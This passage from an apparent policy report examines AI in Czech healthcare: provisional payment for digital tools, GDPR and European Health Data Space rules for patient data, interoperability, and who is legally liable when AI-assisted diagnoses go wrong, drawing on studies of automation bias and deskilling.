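7.84 × (0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999) / 0.001²

or about 23,500 patients in each group, followed for a year. Damage to the retina also develops slowly, so screening is unlikely to show its full effect within a 12-month payment period.

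Retinopathy software has been on the market for years, but there is still little evidence on how it affects patients' health. In April 2026 Metod- och prioriteringsrådet (2026), a council that advises the Swedish region of Skåne on new methods, rated the quality of the evidence on AI reading of retinal images as low to moderate. It wanted any introduction of the technology to include structured follow-up that tracks blindness and impaired sight and, in the shorter term, how many patients need another examination or start treatment.

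Czech insurers could do part of this with the billing codes they have. They know which patients had a positive result and whether an ophthalmologist later examined or treated them. The bills would not show which negative results were wrong, so someone would also have to re-examine a sample of patients with negative results.

The lack of a comparison group is the greater danger, because patients who agree to use an application tend to be more motivated than those who don't and might have done well without it. Germany therefore requires a comparative study before payment becomes permanent. Kajzar's summary, in which payment depends on data from real use, omits this requirement. The Czech funds could get a fair comparison by randomly choosing which clinics start in the first six months and which in the next six. The later clinics would serve as the comparison until they started, and all of them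 would have the tool by the end of the year.

The plan also depends on failed tools losing their payment. Germany has removed some applications, so withdrawal is possible. The Czech record is less encouraging, since the 2023 amendment added 53 procedures to the list and deleted 2, both because newer methods had replaced them and not because a study had shown that they did not work. By the time a tool fails, clinics may have spent half a million crowns on equipment for it, and patients may like it. The safest rule would end payment automatically on a fixed date unless the maker had shown a benefit, so that nobody at the ministry would have to make the unpopular decision to stop paying.

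### The insurers' objections

German insurers object most to the starting price. The maker sets it for the first year, and it has averaged around 500 euros for a prescription that usually lasts three months. Negotiated prices have averaged a little over 200 euros. The insurers argue that they pay the higher price while they still know little about the benefit. Only about one in five applications had sufficient evidence when it entered the scheme, and insurers get no refund if one later fails.

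Makers reply that a study is expensive and that a small company cannot pay for one without income. They also point out that the applications make up a tiny part of German health spending. The German parliament has moved closer to the insurers' position. Ceilings now limit the first-year price, and the negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month even if talks finish later. A 2024 law also requires at least a fifth of that negotiated price to depend on results.

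The makers' argument about study costs supports paying them something, but not letting them choose the amount. France's flat rate seems the better model for the Czech Republic, where the funds have less money and already set a single price for all makers, as with the retinopathy codes. The rate also has to be high enough to attract companies, and the small number of French admissions may mean that France's rate is too low or its conditions too strict.

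The Czech funds have not publicly taken a position on the fast track, but their comments on the November memorandum give some idea of their views. Kapuciánová reported that VZP's director, Ivan Duškov, said new technologies must have a demonstrable benefit for patients and be affordable for public insurance. Provisional payment starts before the benefit is demonstrated, so he would have to accept an exception to the first condition. Martin Balada, president of the association of the other funds, welcomed better coordination as long as it did not limit each fund's power to decide. If each fund can refuse, a tool may get provisional payment for VZP's patients but not for other patients at the same clinic, and its maker would collect less data.

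### Software that patients never see

DiGA would also not cover most of the AI that Czech hospitals use. A German patient gets a prescription, receives an access code and uses the application at home, and the insurer pays once per prescription. Hospitals buy a program that marks nodules on lung scans, and radiologists use it without a prescription. The patient may not know it exists. PECAN comes slightly closer because it covers remote monitoring, in which clinicians follow data from patients at home, but it does not cover reading scans either.

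A Czech fast track copied from DiGA would therefore help makers of applications for depression or diabetes but do little for radiology. For outpatient imaging, the retinopathy codes are a more useful model. The funds could create a code for a mammogram read with AI support. Like the retinopathy codes, it would have one price and be restricted to sites that meet certain conditions, but unlike them it would have an end date.

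Hospital stays would need a different funding method, because they are paid per case and a new billing code would not increase that payment. The insurance funds could pay a temporary supplement for each patient the tool is used on, or share the licence fee during a trial. A supplement for every use would reward hospitals for running the software on patients who don't need it, so a fixed contribution to the licence would probably be safer.

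## How patient data are protected and made usable for AI

A general practitioner might use a program that sends audio of a consultation to its supplier's server and returns a draft note for the doctor to correct and save. The supplier may also want to keep the recording to improve the program, and a university may later want thousands of such notes to study heart disease. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), these are separate uses of the same data, and each needs its own justification.

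### Three uses of one consultation

The GDPR bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Anyone who uses the data also needs one of the legal grounds required for using any personal data.

| Use | Usual justification | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Running the tool on a patient | Providing care and keeping the medical record | Professional secrecy, a contract with the supplier, early deletion of the recording |
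| Improving the tool with that patient's data | The patient's explicit consent | A choice separate from treatment, a right to withdraw |
| Secondary use of many records for research | The exception for scientific research | Removal or replacement of names, a defined purpose, restricted access |

A doctor doesn't need a patient's consent under the GDPR to have software draft the medical record, because Czech law requires doctors to keep one. But the Czech Civil Code generally forbids recording the conversation without permission or another legal reason, so the doctor should ask before switching on the microphone and be ready to type if the patient refuses. Once the doctor has approved the note, there is usually little reason to keep the recording.

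Improving the program helps the supplier's future customers, not this patient's treatment, so the exception for care does not normally cover it. Under the GDPR, a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The practice is the controller of its medical records, but a supplier that decides to train its program on the recordings becomes a controller too. The supplier will usually need the patient's explicit consent, and the practice can't make treatment depend on the answer. Patients can withdraw consent at any time. The supplier can then delete the recording, but it can't easily remove the recording's influence from a model it has already trained.

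A hospital can more easily test a tool on its own past images, because the exception for care also covers managing health services.

The GDPR requires safeguards when personal data are used for research, and the Czech act on personal data processing lists measures such as encryption and logs of who has used the data. In reply to an information request, the health ministry named anonymisation, security and a defined purpose as the main legal conditions for secondary use. The ministry expects detailed rules to come with the European Health Data Space (EHDS).

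### The impact assessment

A hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The GDPR lists large-scale use of health data as one example of such use. In the assessment, the hospital describes what will happen to the data, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures against them.

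For the note-taking program, the description would trace the audio from the microphone to the server and back. The hospital would have to explain why it needs a recording and whether the program could run on a computer in the building instead. The risks include a data leak, a note saved to the wrong patient's record, and the accidental recording of someone in the corridor. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the hospital must consult the Czech Office for Personal Data Protection before it starts.

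The health ministry leaves these assessments mainly to the healthcare provider, because the GDPR places the duty on the data controller. This also makes practical sense, since only the hospital knows who can open the notes and where the microphones are. The supplier must provide information about its product, but the hospital remains responsible for the result.

Small hospitals can share some of this work. The GDPR allows one assessment to cover several similar operations with similar risks, so ten hospitals using the same program could share most of the text and each add a few pages on their own network and staff. The ministry says it is gradually developing guidance on this, and a shared template would be a cheap and useful part of it. A doctor working alone usually doesn't process data on what the GDPR considers a large scale and may not need an assessment, but the other duties still apply.

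### When the supplier uses the cloud

A supplier that handles data only on the hospital's instructions is a "processor", and the GDPR requires a contract between them. Before signing, a small hospital should get written answers to these questions:

1. Where does the supplier store the data, and from which countries can its staff log in? If a support engineer in India opens a recording, the data have left the EU, and the transfer needs its own legal safeguards.
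2. Which other companies receive the data? A note-taking program may send the sound to one company for transcription and the text to another for the summary. The hospital has to authorise such subcontractors.
3. May any of them use the data to train their models? A clause about "improving our services" may allow it.
4. How long do recordings, transcripts and backups remain on the servers?
5. Who holds the encryption keys, and can the hospital see who has opened a record?
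6. How soon will the supplier report a leak? Once the hospital learns of one, it normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection office.
7. How will the hospital get its data back when the contract ends, and how will doctors work if the service fails?

A hospital with two IT staff can't inspect a data centre, so it has to rely on independent security audits and its contract. Ministerstvo zdravotnictví's *Národní strategie elektronického zdravotnictví* (2026), the e-health strategy for 2025–2035, includes plans for uniform security standards for providers and their IT suppliers. If the ministry introduced them, one check of a supplier could serve many hospitals.

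### Anonymised and pseudonymised data

Pseudonymised data have a code in place of each name, and someone keeps the key that links codes to names. They remain personal data for whoever has the key, so the GDPR applies. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymised data, from which nobody can reasonably identify a person.

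Deleting names and destroying the key that links records to patients is often not enough to make data anonymous. For example, a research file might still list each patient's sex, year of birth, village and date of admission to hospital. In a village of 1,000 people, only five or six women share a birth year, and probably only one of them was admitted on 12 March. A neighbour who drove her to hospital could find her row and learn that she had once been treated for depression.

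The hospital could replace the year of birth with a ten-year age group, the village with a district of 100,000 people, and the date with a quarter of the year. About 5,500 women in the district would match her age group. If 5 percent of them went to hospital in that quarter, the neighbour would find about 280 matching rows. But the file would be useless for studying weekly changes in the risk of a second heart attack, and a very rare diagnosis could still identify a patient.

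Notes from a consultation are harder to anonymise than tables. A program can delete names and addresses but miss a remark that the patient is the mayor's wife or the only survivor of a well-known accident. Recordings are harder still, because people can recognise a voice. A supplier that promises to train its program only on anonymised consultations should have to explain how it anonymises them.

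Linking databases makes it easier to identify people, because each added detail narrows the group a record could belong to. In *Data ze zdravotnických registrů mají být propojována s údaji o odpracovaných směnách*, Trojánek (2026) objects on behalf of the group Digitální svobody to a bill that would allow the state to link health registers with employers' reports, which would identify workers in hazardous jobs and count their shifts. Trojánek warns of totalitarian control and argues that people would find it even harder to learn what happens to their data. The warning seems too sweeping, since the link could also show which jobs make people ill. The objection about transparency is stronger, and the state could partly address it by publishing every link and its purpose.

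### What the European Health Data Space changes

The EHDS is an EU regulation that covers patients' access to their own records and the secondary use of health data. The text published by the Council of the EU gives the COVID-19 pandemic, when authorities needed good health data quickly, as one reason for the regulation.

Patients will be able to see the main parts of their electronic record free of charge, download them, add information and ask for corrections. They will also be able to see who has opened the record and restrict access to parts of it, though a doctor may then miss something important. A Czech patient who falls ill in Spain could let the doctor there read a summary with allergies and current medicines.

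A researcher or company that wants data for secondary use will go through these steps:

1. Find suitable data in a public catalogue.
2. Apply to the national health data access body, describing the purpose, the data and the safeguards. An applicant who needs pseudonymised data has to explain why anonymised data would not do.
3. Wait for a decision, normally up to three months.
4. Wait for the data. Hospitals and other holders normally have three months to supply them, and the access body has two more to prepare them.
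5. Work with the data in a secure computing environment and take out only results that identify nobody.

So the process could take eight months even without extensions. Permitted uses of the data include training and testing AI for healthcare. Forbidden uses include advertising and decisions that harm a person, such as refusing insurance. Before taking a trained model out of the secure environment, a company would presumably have to show that it doesn't reveal individual patients.

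Patients can opt out of this use of their data at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later, but nobody will ask for their consent first. Opting out doesn't affect permits that the access body has already granted, and a member state may allow exceptions for certain public tasks. Supporters argue that getting consent from millions of people is impractical and that those who agree are not typical of all patients. Opponents reply that silence is not agreement, especially if people have never heard of the scheme. An opt-out can distort the data too. Researchers would lose little if 3 percent of all patients left, but if 30 percent of those with a psychiatric diagnosis did, a model trained on the remaining data could work badly for such patients.

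| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation comes into force and the transition begins |
| 26 March 2027 | General date of application, with the main provisions still postponed |
| 26 March 2029 | Patients' rights and cross-border exchange for summaries and prescriptions; secondary use of most data |
| 26 March 2031 | Patients' rights and exchange for scans, test results and discharge reports; secondary use of genetic, clinical trial and some other data |
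| 26 March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can join the network for secondary use |

Czech developers will therefore get at most nine months of access under the EHDS before the AI strategy ends. The regulation also exempts very small businesses, which most Czech general practices are, from supplying data for secondary use unless national law includes them. Without such a law, the Czech primary care records that could help correct the problem Kajzar warned about, models trained on American patients, would mostly stay in the practices.

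Czech preparation is under way but incomplete. The state chose ÚZIS, the institute of health statistics, and its national information system as the main node for sharing data with the rest of the EU, according to NZIP's *Elektronizace zdravotnictví* (2025). ÚZIS also has a plan for the secondary use of its data. NZIP's *Strategický rámec rozvoje péče o zdraví v České republice do roku 2030* presented the plan as preparation for the EHDS and gave February 2024 as the target for having it ready to publish. The e-health strategy still lists basic tasks, including setting up bodies to run and supervise data sharing and an authority to check software for medical records. Czech patients will also need a simple way to opt out. An obvious place for this would be the state's mobile app EZKarta, which already shows people their vaccinations and screening examinations.

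### The Czech starting point

The National Health Information System (NZIS) is the strongest part of the Czech data infrastructure. Providers must report to its registers by law and do not need each patient's consent. The registers therefore cover nearly everyone, unlike a study of volunteers.

NZIS mostly contains coded reports about diagnoses, hospital stays and deaths, not scans or conversations, so a company could not use it alone to train a program to read mammograms. But with the right permissions, a hospital could link its images to the national cancer register to check which cancers such a program had missed. It would also find tumours that doctors at other hospitals diagnosed later.

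Data exchange between providers is much weaker. Hospitals can send scans to each other across the Czech Republic and Slovakia, but in August 2025 they could not exchange the accompanying reports in a standard form, according to NZIP. For years, the makers of their software were not required to follow common standards.

The digitalisation act, *Zákon o elektronizaci zdravotnictví* (2021), sets the conditions for sharing data securely. The Czech parliament extended it with *Zákon č. 236/2025 Sb.* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The amended act provides for central registers of providers, health workers and patients. Every patient receives an identifier that, unlike the Czech birth number, contains no information about the patient. The act also provides for electronic referrals and a network through which providers, patients and insurers can exchange documents.

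Few providers use these services so far. In October 2026, 34 hospitals were connected to the central services, about 9,000 health workers used the ministry's portal each month, and doctors had issued 2,800 electronic referrals in the pilot, Brejlová reported in *Papírové žádanky mají definitivně skončit*. Referrals were up from 260 in March.

The government wants to make much of this compulsory through a further amendment, which it approved on 9 November 2026 and sent to parliament two days later. The amendment would require electronic referrals for scans, specialist consultations and physiotherapy from July 2027 and for laboratory tests from January 2028, and electronic medical records from 2029. Pardubické novinky's *Stát chce sdílet zdravotní data. Kdo ochrání soukromí pacientů?* reports that parliament has not yet approved these dates.

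Private doctors object to the cost, which their coalition put at up to 15 billion crowns in total and about 100,000 crowns for an ordinary practice. Dental practices would pay 150,000 to 250,000 crowns. Even at 250,000 crowns each, 15 billion would pay for 60,000 practices, far more than the country has, so the total must include something else, perhaps several years of running costs. By comparison, the ministry had invested about a billion crowns in its current digitalisation projects by June, according to Týden.cz's *Povinné e-žádanky na vyšetření se blíží, resort zveřejnil harmonogram* (2026). The doctors also complain that hospitals received support for digitalisation and they did not, which is more convincing than their estimate of the total cost.

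Wider sharing also raises the question of what insurers may see. They already have the diagnoses and procedures that providers bill. Pardubické novinky reported, citing the data protection office, that insurers' review doctors may look into medical records only as far as a check requires. A planned insurance reform would make insurers more responsible for the quality of care, so they would need to know about complications and repeated hospital stays. They could do much of this work with pseudonymised records, since comparing hospitals' complication rates doesn't require patients' names.

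### Free text and closed software

Standards matter for the note-taking program because other software can misread free text that a doctor would easily understand. Suppose the draft says that the patient "took warfarin until last week, stopped because of bleeding". A program that checks prescriptions might find the word "warfarin" and wrongly treat the drug as current. It could read the record reliably if the medicine, the dose and the date of stopping were in separate fields.

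This is why Kajzar complains that other programs can't use free text. On Root.cz, he adds that doctors then have to move pieces of the text into the right fields by hand. His conclusion is slightly too strong, since newer language models can extract a medicine and its status from a sentence fairly well. But a second program that extracts facts from the first one's text can add its own mistakes, possibly without a doctor checking them. Creating the fields during the consultation is safer because the doctor can still ask the patient.

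In another post, *Když spolu zdravotnické systémy mluví* on Root.cz, Kajzar describes how this could work. Doctors would write or speak as they do now, the software would suggest a term from a standard list, and the doctor would only have to confirm it. A note that required dozens of clicks would lose its value. A speaker at the October meeting Kajzar describes pointed out that exporting a referral is easy, but the other system has to accept it correctly and interpret its terms. *Strategie Interoperability* (Kružík, 2025) also lists common terminology among the main challenges, along with agreeing on a "reasonable" degree of standardisation.

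Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep their software closed. A supplier can't charge extra for its own note-taking program if a practice can connect any other, and a practice that can export its records can leave more easily. Opening a system also costs money and creates new security risks, so not every refusal is selfish. Kajzar heard at the October meeting, where competing makers discussed common standards, that the age of dependence on one supplier was "(hopefully) over". But Michal Čarvaš, director of the hospital in Prachatice, said in November that makers of hospital systems did not want to let other programs in, according to Impuls' *Schválené eŽádanky si nerozumějí s programy nemocnic. A problémů mají víc* (2026). Makers who attend a meeting about standards are probably the most willing to open their systems, so the director's experience seems the better guide for now.

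The AI strategy's first action plans are to cover data infrastructure, Domácí Politika reported, but none of the accounts of the strategy mentions requiring suppliers to open their systems.

The e-health strategy is more specific. By 2035, the health ministry aims to write a method for avoiding dependence on one supplier when hospitals buy and run software. It also plans a national test environment, open to small companies, where developers could use anonymised data to test exchanges with other systems and apply for voluntary pre-certification. Until these exist, a hospital can write its own conditions into a tender, such as a documented interface and a full export of records at a fixed price, but a general practitioner with one computer has little power to negotiate such terms.

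The EHDS will require medical records software to send and receive the main types of data in a common European format, and will bar makers from building in obstacles to exporting records when a customer changes supplier. These rules apply from 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions and from 2031 for scans, test results and discharge reports. They do not cover ordinary notes from a doctor's practice, but the Czech state intends to standardise outpatient reports as well.

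A standard for exchanging finished reports doesn't require a practice's software to accept a draft from an outside AI program during the consultation. The ministry would have to add that requirement separately, or insurers could make standard fields and an open interface a condition of helping to pay for note-taking tools. Suppliers that kept their software closed to outside programs would then lose sales.

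## Who answers for a decision made with AI

The strategy's principle is that AI assists while the clinician decides and remains responsible. Kajzar, summarising the strategy on Root.cz, writes that the doctor always makes the final medical decision and bears the legal liability. In the post carried by Zdrávko ČR, Vojtěch said only that health workers must remain responsible for decisions about care. SÚKL likewise tells patients that the doctor is responsible for their treatment.

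The principle combines three claims:

- A person makes the final decision.
- That person can in practice judge whether the AI output is right.
- That person bears the legal liability if the decision harms the patient.

A hospital can make the first claim true by requiring a doctor to sign every report. Whether the second is true depends on how much time and skill the doctor has. A radiologist who signs 300 AI-assisted reports in a day has formally made 300 decisions but probably hasn't judged every AI output. The third is mostly untrue for doctors employed by a hospital, and it is a matter of law, which a ministry strategy cannot change.

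Even the first claim is open to interpretation. Domácí Politika reported that the final decision is to stay "under human oversight". Unlike Kajzar's version, this wording could allow software to clear normal X-rays by itself while a radiologist checks a sample.

### The standard of due care

A Czech doctor does not have to cure the patient or always reach the right diagnosis. The law asks whether the doctor proceeded correctly, as Šustek and Šolc (2025), in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, explain. The Health Services Act of 2011 sets three conditions, and care has to meet all of them:

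1. It follows scientific knowledge and recognised medical procedures.
2. It respects the individual patient.
3. It takes account of the actual conditions and possibilities at the time.

The medical profession largely determines the first condition through its guidelines and literature, but few guidelines cover AI so far. Šustek and Šolc expect the standard to cover what a doctor enters into a tool and how the doctor handles the result. A doctor who gave a tool an incomplete list of medicines could therefore be at fault even if the tool worked correctly.

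The second condition matters because AI tends to do worse on unusual cases. A doctor who applied a recommended dose without considering the patient's failing kidneys would breach the standard, whether the recommendation came from software or a textbook.

Under the third condition, a hospital that doesn't have AI does nothing wrong by working without it. This could change as AI enters professional guidelines, one of the strategy's eight areas. Once a guideline recommends AI for reading lung scans, a hospital that has the software but doesn't use it may have to explain why. The condition would still protect a hospital that doesn't have the software and isn't required to.

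Šustek and Šolc compare asking a general chatbot to looking something up in a book or a search engine. The law neither requires nor forbids it, but the doctor is fully responsible for deciding how far to trust the answer. If ChatGPT gives a made-up dose and the doctor prescribes it, the chatbot's mistake does not excuse the doctor.

### What the patient must prove, and who pays

A patient who sues over a breach of the standard generally has to prove the breach, the harm and the causal link between them. The link is often the hardest to prove. If a radiologist overlooked a tumour, for example, the patient also has to show that earlier treatment would have led to a better result. Czech courts can ease the burden of proof when a provider has not kept the necessary records, which is another reason to store the AI output.

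The provider normally pays compensation. A hospital is liable for its employees and must carry liability insurance. It can recover part of this from a negligent employee, but the Labour Code normally caps the amount at four and a half times the employee's average monthly earnings. For a radiologist earning 120,000 crowns a month, the limit is 540,000 crowns, even if the patient receives 5 million. A general practitioner who runs a practice is the provider, so the doctor and the insurer bear the claim.

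Criminal and disciplinary liability falls on the individual doctor. A doctor whose negligence seriously injures a patient can face prosecution, and the Czech Medical Chamber can discipline its members. The statement that the doctor bears legal liability is therefore most accurate for the most serious mistakes.

The Civil Code also has rules under which someone may have to pay although no doctor made a mistake:

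| Source of the harm | Who pays | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| A defective thing used in providing care (section 2936) | The provider | None, once the patient has proved the defect and the harm |
| A thing that causes harm by its own nature (section 2937) | Whoever should have supervised it, usually the provider | Proper supervision |
| A defective product (section 2939) | The maker | Several, for example that the defect arose after sale |

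An AI tool can give a wrong output without being defective. Šustek and Šolc compare a tool's normal error rate to a car's braking distance, which can contribute to an accident even when the brakes work. A defect would be something like a sudden drop in reliability, which a patient would struggle to prove because the inner workings of AI are hard to examine.

They therefore expect section 2937 to matter more. It fits a case in which the doctor uses the tool correctly, the tool gives a wrong answer, and nobody with the doctor's training could have noticed the mistake. Some Czech lawyers object that the section does not apply to things used in treating a patient. If it does apply, the provider can avoid paying by showing that it updated and secured the software and supervised its use. The AI Act's duties for hospitals will give courts a more precise measure of proper supervision. *Obligations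 of healthcare providers when using artificial intelligence systems* (Doležal and Doležal, 2026) analyses these duties in detail.

Administrative software falls under a different rule, which covers harm caused by running a business. Courts have long excluded medical practice itself from this rule, but it could apply if a scheduling program lost an urgent referral. The provider would then have to prove that it had taken all reasonable care.

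### The maker's liability under the new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes it easier to claim against the maker. Patients can still sue under other national rules, so a claim against the maker does not replace one against the hospital.

The patient still has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but gets more help. Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive* lists new rights to evidence, presumptions about the defect and its effects, and longer deadlines for injuries that appear late. A patient with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the maker disclose evidence, such as test results for a particular version. The court presumes a defect if:

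- the maker does not disclose the evidence as ordered,
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough for the patient to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the maker can try to rebut the presumption. This may be the most useful change for medical AI, since few patients could afford an expert to analyse a neural network.

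The directive also covers products used in providing healthcare. Šustek and Šolc follow a reading of the present Czech rules under which the maker is liable only when consumers use a product directly. The rules would then cover a heart monitor worn at home but not a program for reading X-rays in a hospital.

The Czech Republic had not transposed the directive by early December 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Trade submitted a draft amendment to the Civil Code on 23 December 2025, according to epravo.cz's *Problematické aspekty změn v úpravě odpovědnosti za škodu způsobenou vadou výrobku* (2026). The government approved it in August 2026, as Mikešová reported in *Do občanského zákoníku míří novinka* (2026).

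*Návrh pořadu 38. schůze* (Poslanecká sněmovna, 2026), the lower house's proposed agenda for a session starting on 3 December, then lists a government bill amending the Civil Code for its first reading. The agenda doesn't describe the bill's content, but the timing suggests that it is this one. Unlike some other bills on the agenda, it isn't listed for a shortened procedure that allows approval at first reading. It would need two more readings, passage through the Senate and the president's signature, so the country will almost certainly miss the 9 December deadline.

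The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. Until the amendment takes effect, a patient who sues a maker has to rely on the existing Civil Code. A Czech court must interpret the Code in line with the directive where the wording allows. The court could probably treat software as a product already, since the Code counts intangible things as movable property, but it could hardly add presumptions that the Code does not contain.

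Tools already on the market stay under the old product liability rules, according to epravo.cz's *Nová směrnice o odpovědnosti za vadné výrobky (PLD)*. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive's original wording was "after 9 December", which would have excluded products launched that day, and Rada EU's *Oprava směrnice Evropského parlamentu a Rady (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date. An update that substantially changes an older tool could bring it under the new rules.

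### A missed nodule, two ways

Suppose an AI tool marks a chest X-ray as clear and the radiologist agrees. A year later the patient has advanced lung cancer, and another doctor finds a nodule on the old X-ray.

Šustek and Šolc propose testing whether someone with the radiologist's qualifications and role should have recognised the output as wrong. If a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule, the hospital is liable for a breach of the standard, even though the software missed it too. The nodule is easier to see when its location is known, so a fair expert would first read the old image without that knowledge.

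If the nodule was too faint for a competent radiologist to see, there was no breach. The patient could try a claim under section 2937, but would face the objection that the radiologist would have missed the nodule without the tool too, so the tool left the patient no worse off. The claim would be stronger if the hospital had used the software to replace a second reader who might have noticed the nodule.

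The maker is not liable just because the tool missed one nodule, since even a good tool misses some. The patient would need evidence that the installed version performed much worse than the maker stated, for example with a sensitivity of 70 percent instead of 90. A hospital that regularly tests its tools might have this evidence, but a single patient almost certainly would not.

Now suppose the tool marks the nodule and the radiologist dismisses it as a scar. The tool was right, so the patient has no real case against its maker. The hospital could be liable, and so could the radiologist personally if the negligence was serious enough for a prosecution. A court would ask whether the dismissal was reasonable given what the radiologist could see and knew about the patient. Overruling the tool is not in itself a breach, since many of its alarms are false.

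The evidence is much worse for the hospital this time because the record contains a mark exactly where the cancer was. A note such as "unchanged since the 2023 image" would protect the radiologist far better than an unexplained click on "reject".

Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people judge these situations in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). They gave 1,334 American adults a description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and randomly varied the role of AI. In the lung cancer case, these shares sided with the patient:

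| Role of AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| AI flagged the cancer and the radiologist overruled it | 78.7% |
| AI missed the cancer too | 63.5% |
| The radiologist did not use AI | 65.2% |

Agreeing with the AI protected the radiologist almost no more than working alone, but a radiologist who overruled a correct alarm lost a good deal of sympathy. Czech courts have no juries, and a judge with an expert's report may reason differently. But if Czech radiologists expect the same reaction, they will find it safer to follow every alarm and order a CT scan. Patients would then have more unnecessary scans and biopsies, which seldom lead to lawsuits.

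### Kajzar's dilemma

On Root.cz, Kajzar calls the principle of human oversight ethically right but sees a practical dilemma. AI saves no time if doctors have to check every step of its reasoning by hand, but their professional judgement may gradually fade if they trust its output uncritically.

In the general practice example used earlier for validation, the tool flagged 108 of 1,000 patients and missed one of the ten who were ill. A radiologist who read only the flagged images would avoid 89 percent of the reading but miss the tenth patient. Reading all 1,000 images might find that patient but would not reduce the radiologist's work.

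The dilemma is less severe for some other uses. Correcting a drafted note can take less time than writing one, and a tool that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue helps even if a doctor still reads every scan. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI reduced the reading workload even though a radiologist still read every image.

Kajzar cites no experiments on either danger, but there are some. Over-reliance is the better documented. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI had suggested a rating for each image, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

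| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists made mistakes more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. This is strong evidence against the second claim in the strategy's principle, that the person in charge can judge the output. The test involved no real patients, so radiologists might be more careful at work. On the other hand, about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and doctors have less reason to stay alert when a tool errs much less often than that.

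Knowing about AI's weaknesses may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, into two groups. The doctors worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a chatbot's advice. For one group, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with correct advice.

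The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after they began using AI to point out polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

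The decline is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than loss of skill. The patients examined before and after AI was introduced were different people, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded. Even with AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less than their doctors had found without it before its introduction. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The result doesn't prove that AI caused the decline, but it is a good reason for Czech centres using ColoMaia to track what their doctors find without it.

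Together, the experiments support Kajzar's worry about uncritical trust more firmly than his worry about fading judgement. A hospital can reduce uncritical trust by having radiologists record their own finding before they see the AI output. This takes time, so it makes most sense where a missed finding would be most serious. Regular sessions without the tool would help radiologists maintain their judgement and prepare the department for software failures.

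The AI Act will require makers of high-risk tools to design them so that the person in charge can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, and override or stop them. Hospitals will also have to give the people they assign to oversee a tool the training and authority to do so. A doctor who has the authority to overrule a tool but only 30 seconds per image would meet these requirements formally without being able to oversee the tool properly.

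### The planned guideline on due care

The ministry plans to issue guidelines that define the standard of due care for working with AI. Kajzar writes on Root.cz that doctors are to learn from the guidelines what guarantees to require from software suppliers and how far their own legal certainty extends. The ministry has not yet published them.

The ministry's general texts on AI will probably be advisory, like the earlier ones, but they could still influence a court because the legal standard refers to recognised medical procedures. A ministry text carries most weight when the relevant medical society agrees with it, since the profession largely decides what is correct. In its reply to the information request, the ministry said it would also prepare clinical guidelines with medical experts. These may matter more in court than a general text on AI.

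To settle the nodule cases, the guidelines would have to specify whether a radiologist must read the image before seeing the AI result, how much explanation a rejected alarm needs, and when a doctor may rely on a tool without repeating its work. They could also recommend that hospitals ask suppliers for measured error rates, notice of every update, access to logs and a share of any compensation.

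Strict guidelines would also create a risk. If they required doctors to verify every AI output independently, a doctor too busy to do so would be in breach, and the patient's lawyer could cite the guidelines as evidence. The third condition of the legal standard offers some protection because it takes account of what was possible. The ministry would do better to set checks by type of use and require hospitals to allow enough time for them.

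### Liability and self-learning systems

In the same reply, the ministry said law and methods were still developing in several areas, including liability for the decisions of AI systems and the clinical use of self-learning algorithms. It said experts were discussing these issues at national and European level.

Šustek and Šolc argue that existing Czech liability law can divide losses fairly as long as fully autonomous systems stay out of clinical practice. They also reject the idea, raised by the European Parliament in 2017, of making an AI system a legal person, because it would need money to pay patients and hospitals already have insurance for that. Other lawyers want special rules because AI changes while in use and more parties influence it.

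Both views can be right, since the rules exist but the courts have not yet worked out how they apply. The judgments that keep medical practice outside the rule on running a business date from 1997 to 2010, before the present Civil Code took effect in 2014, and lawyers disagree on how far they still apply. The EU will not settle the matter soon either, because in 2025 the European Commission withdrew the separate directive on AI liability it had proposed in 2022. The directive would have helped patients when evidence about a high-risk system was missing, but it did not cover contractual claims, and most Czech healthcare is provided under a contract.

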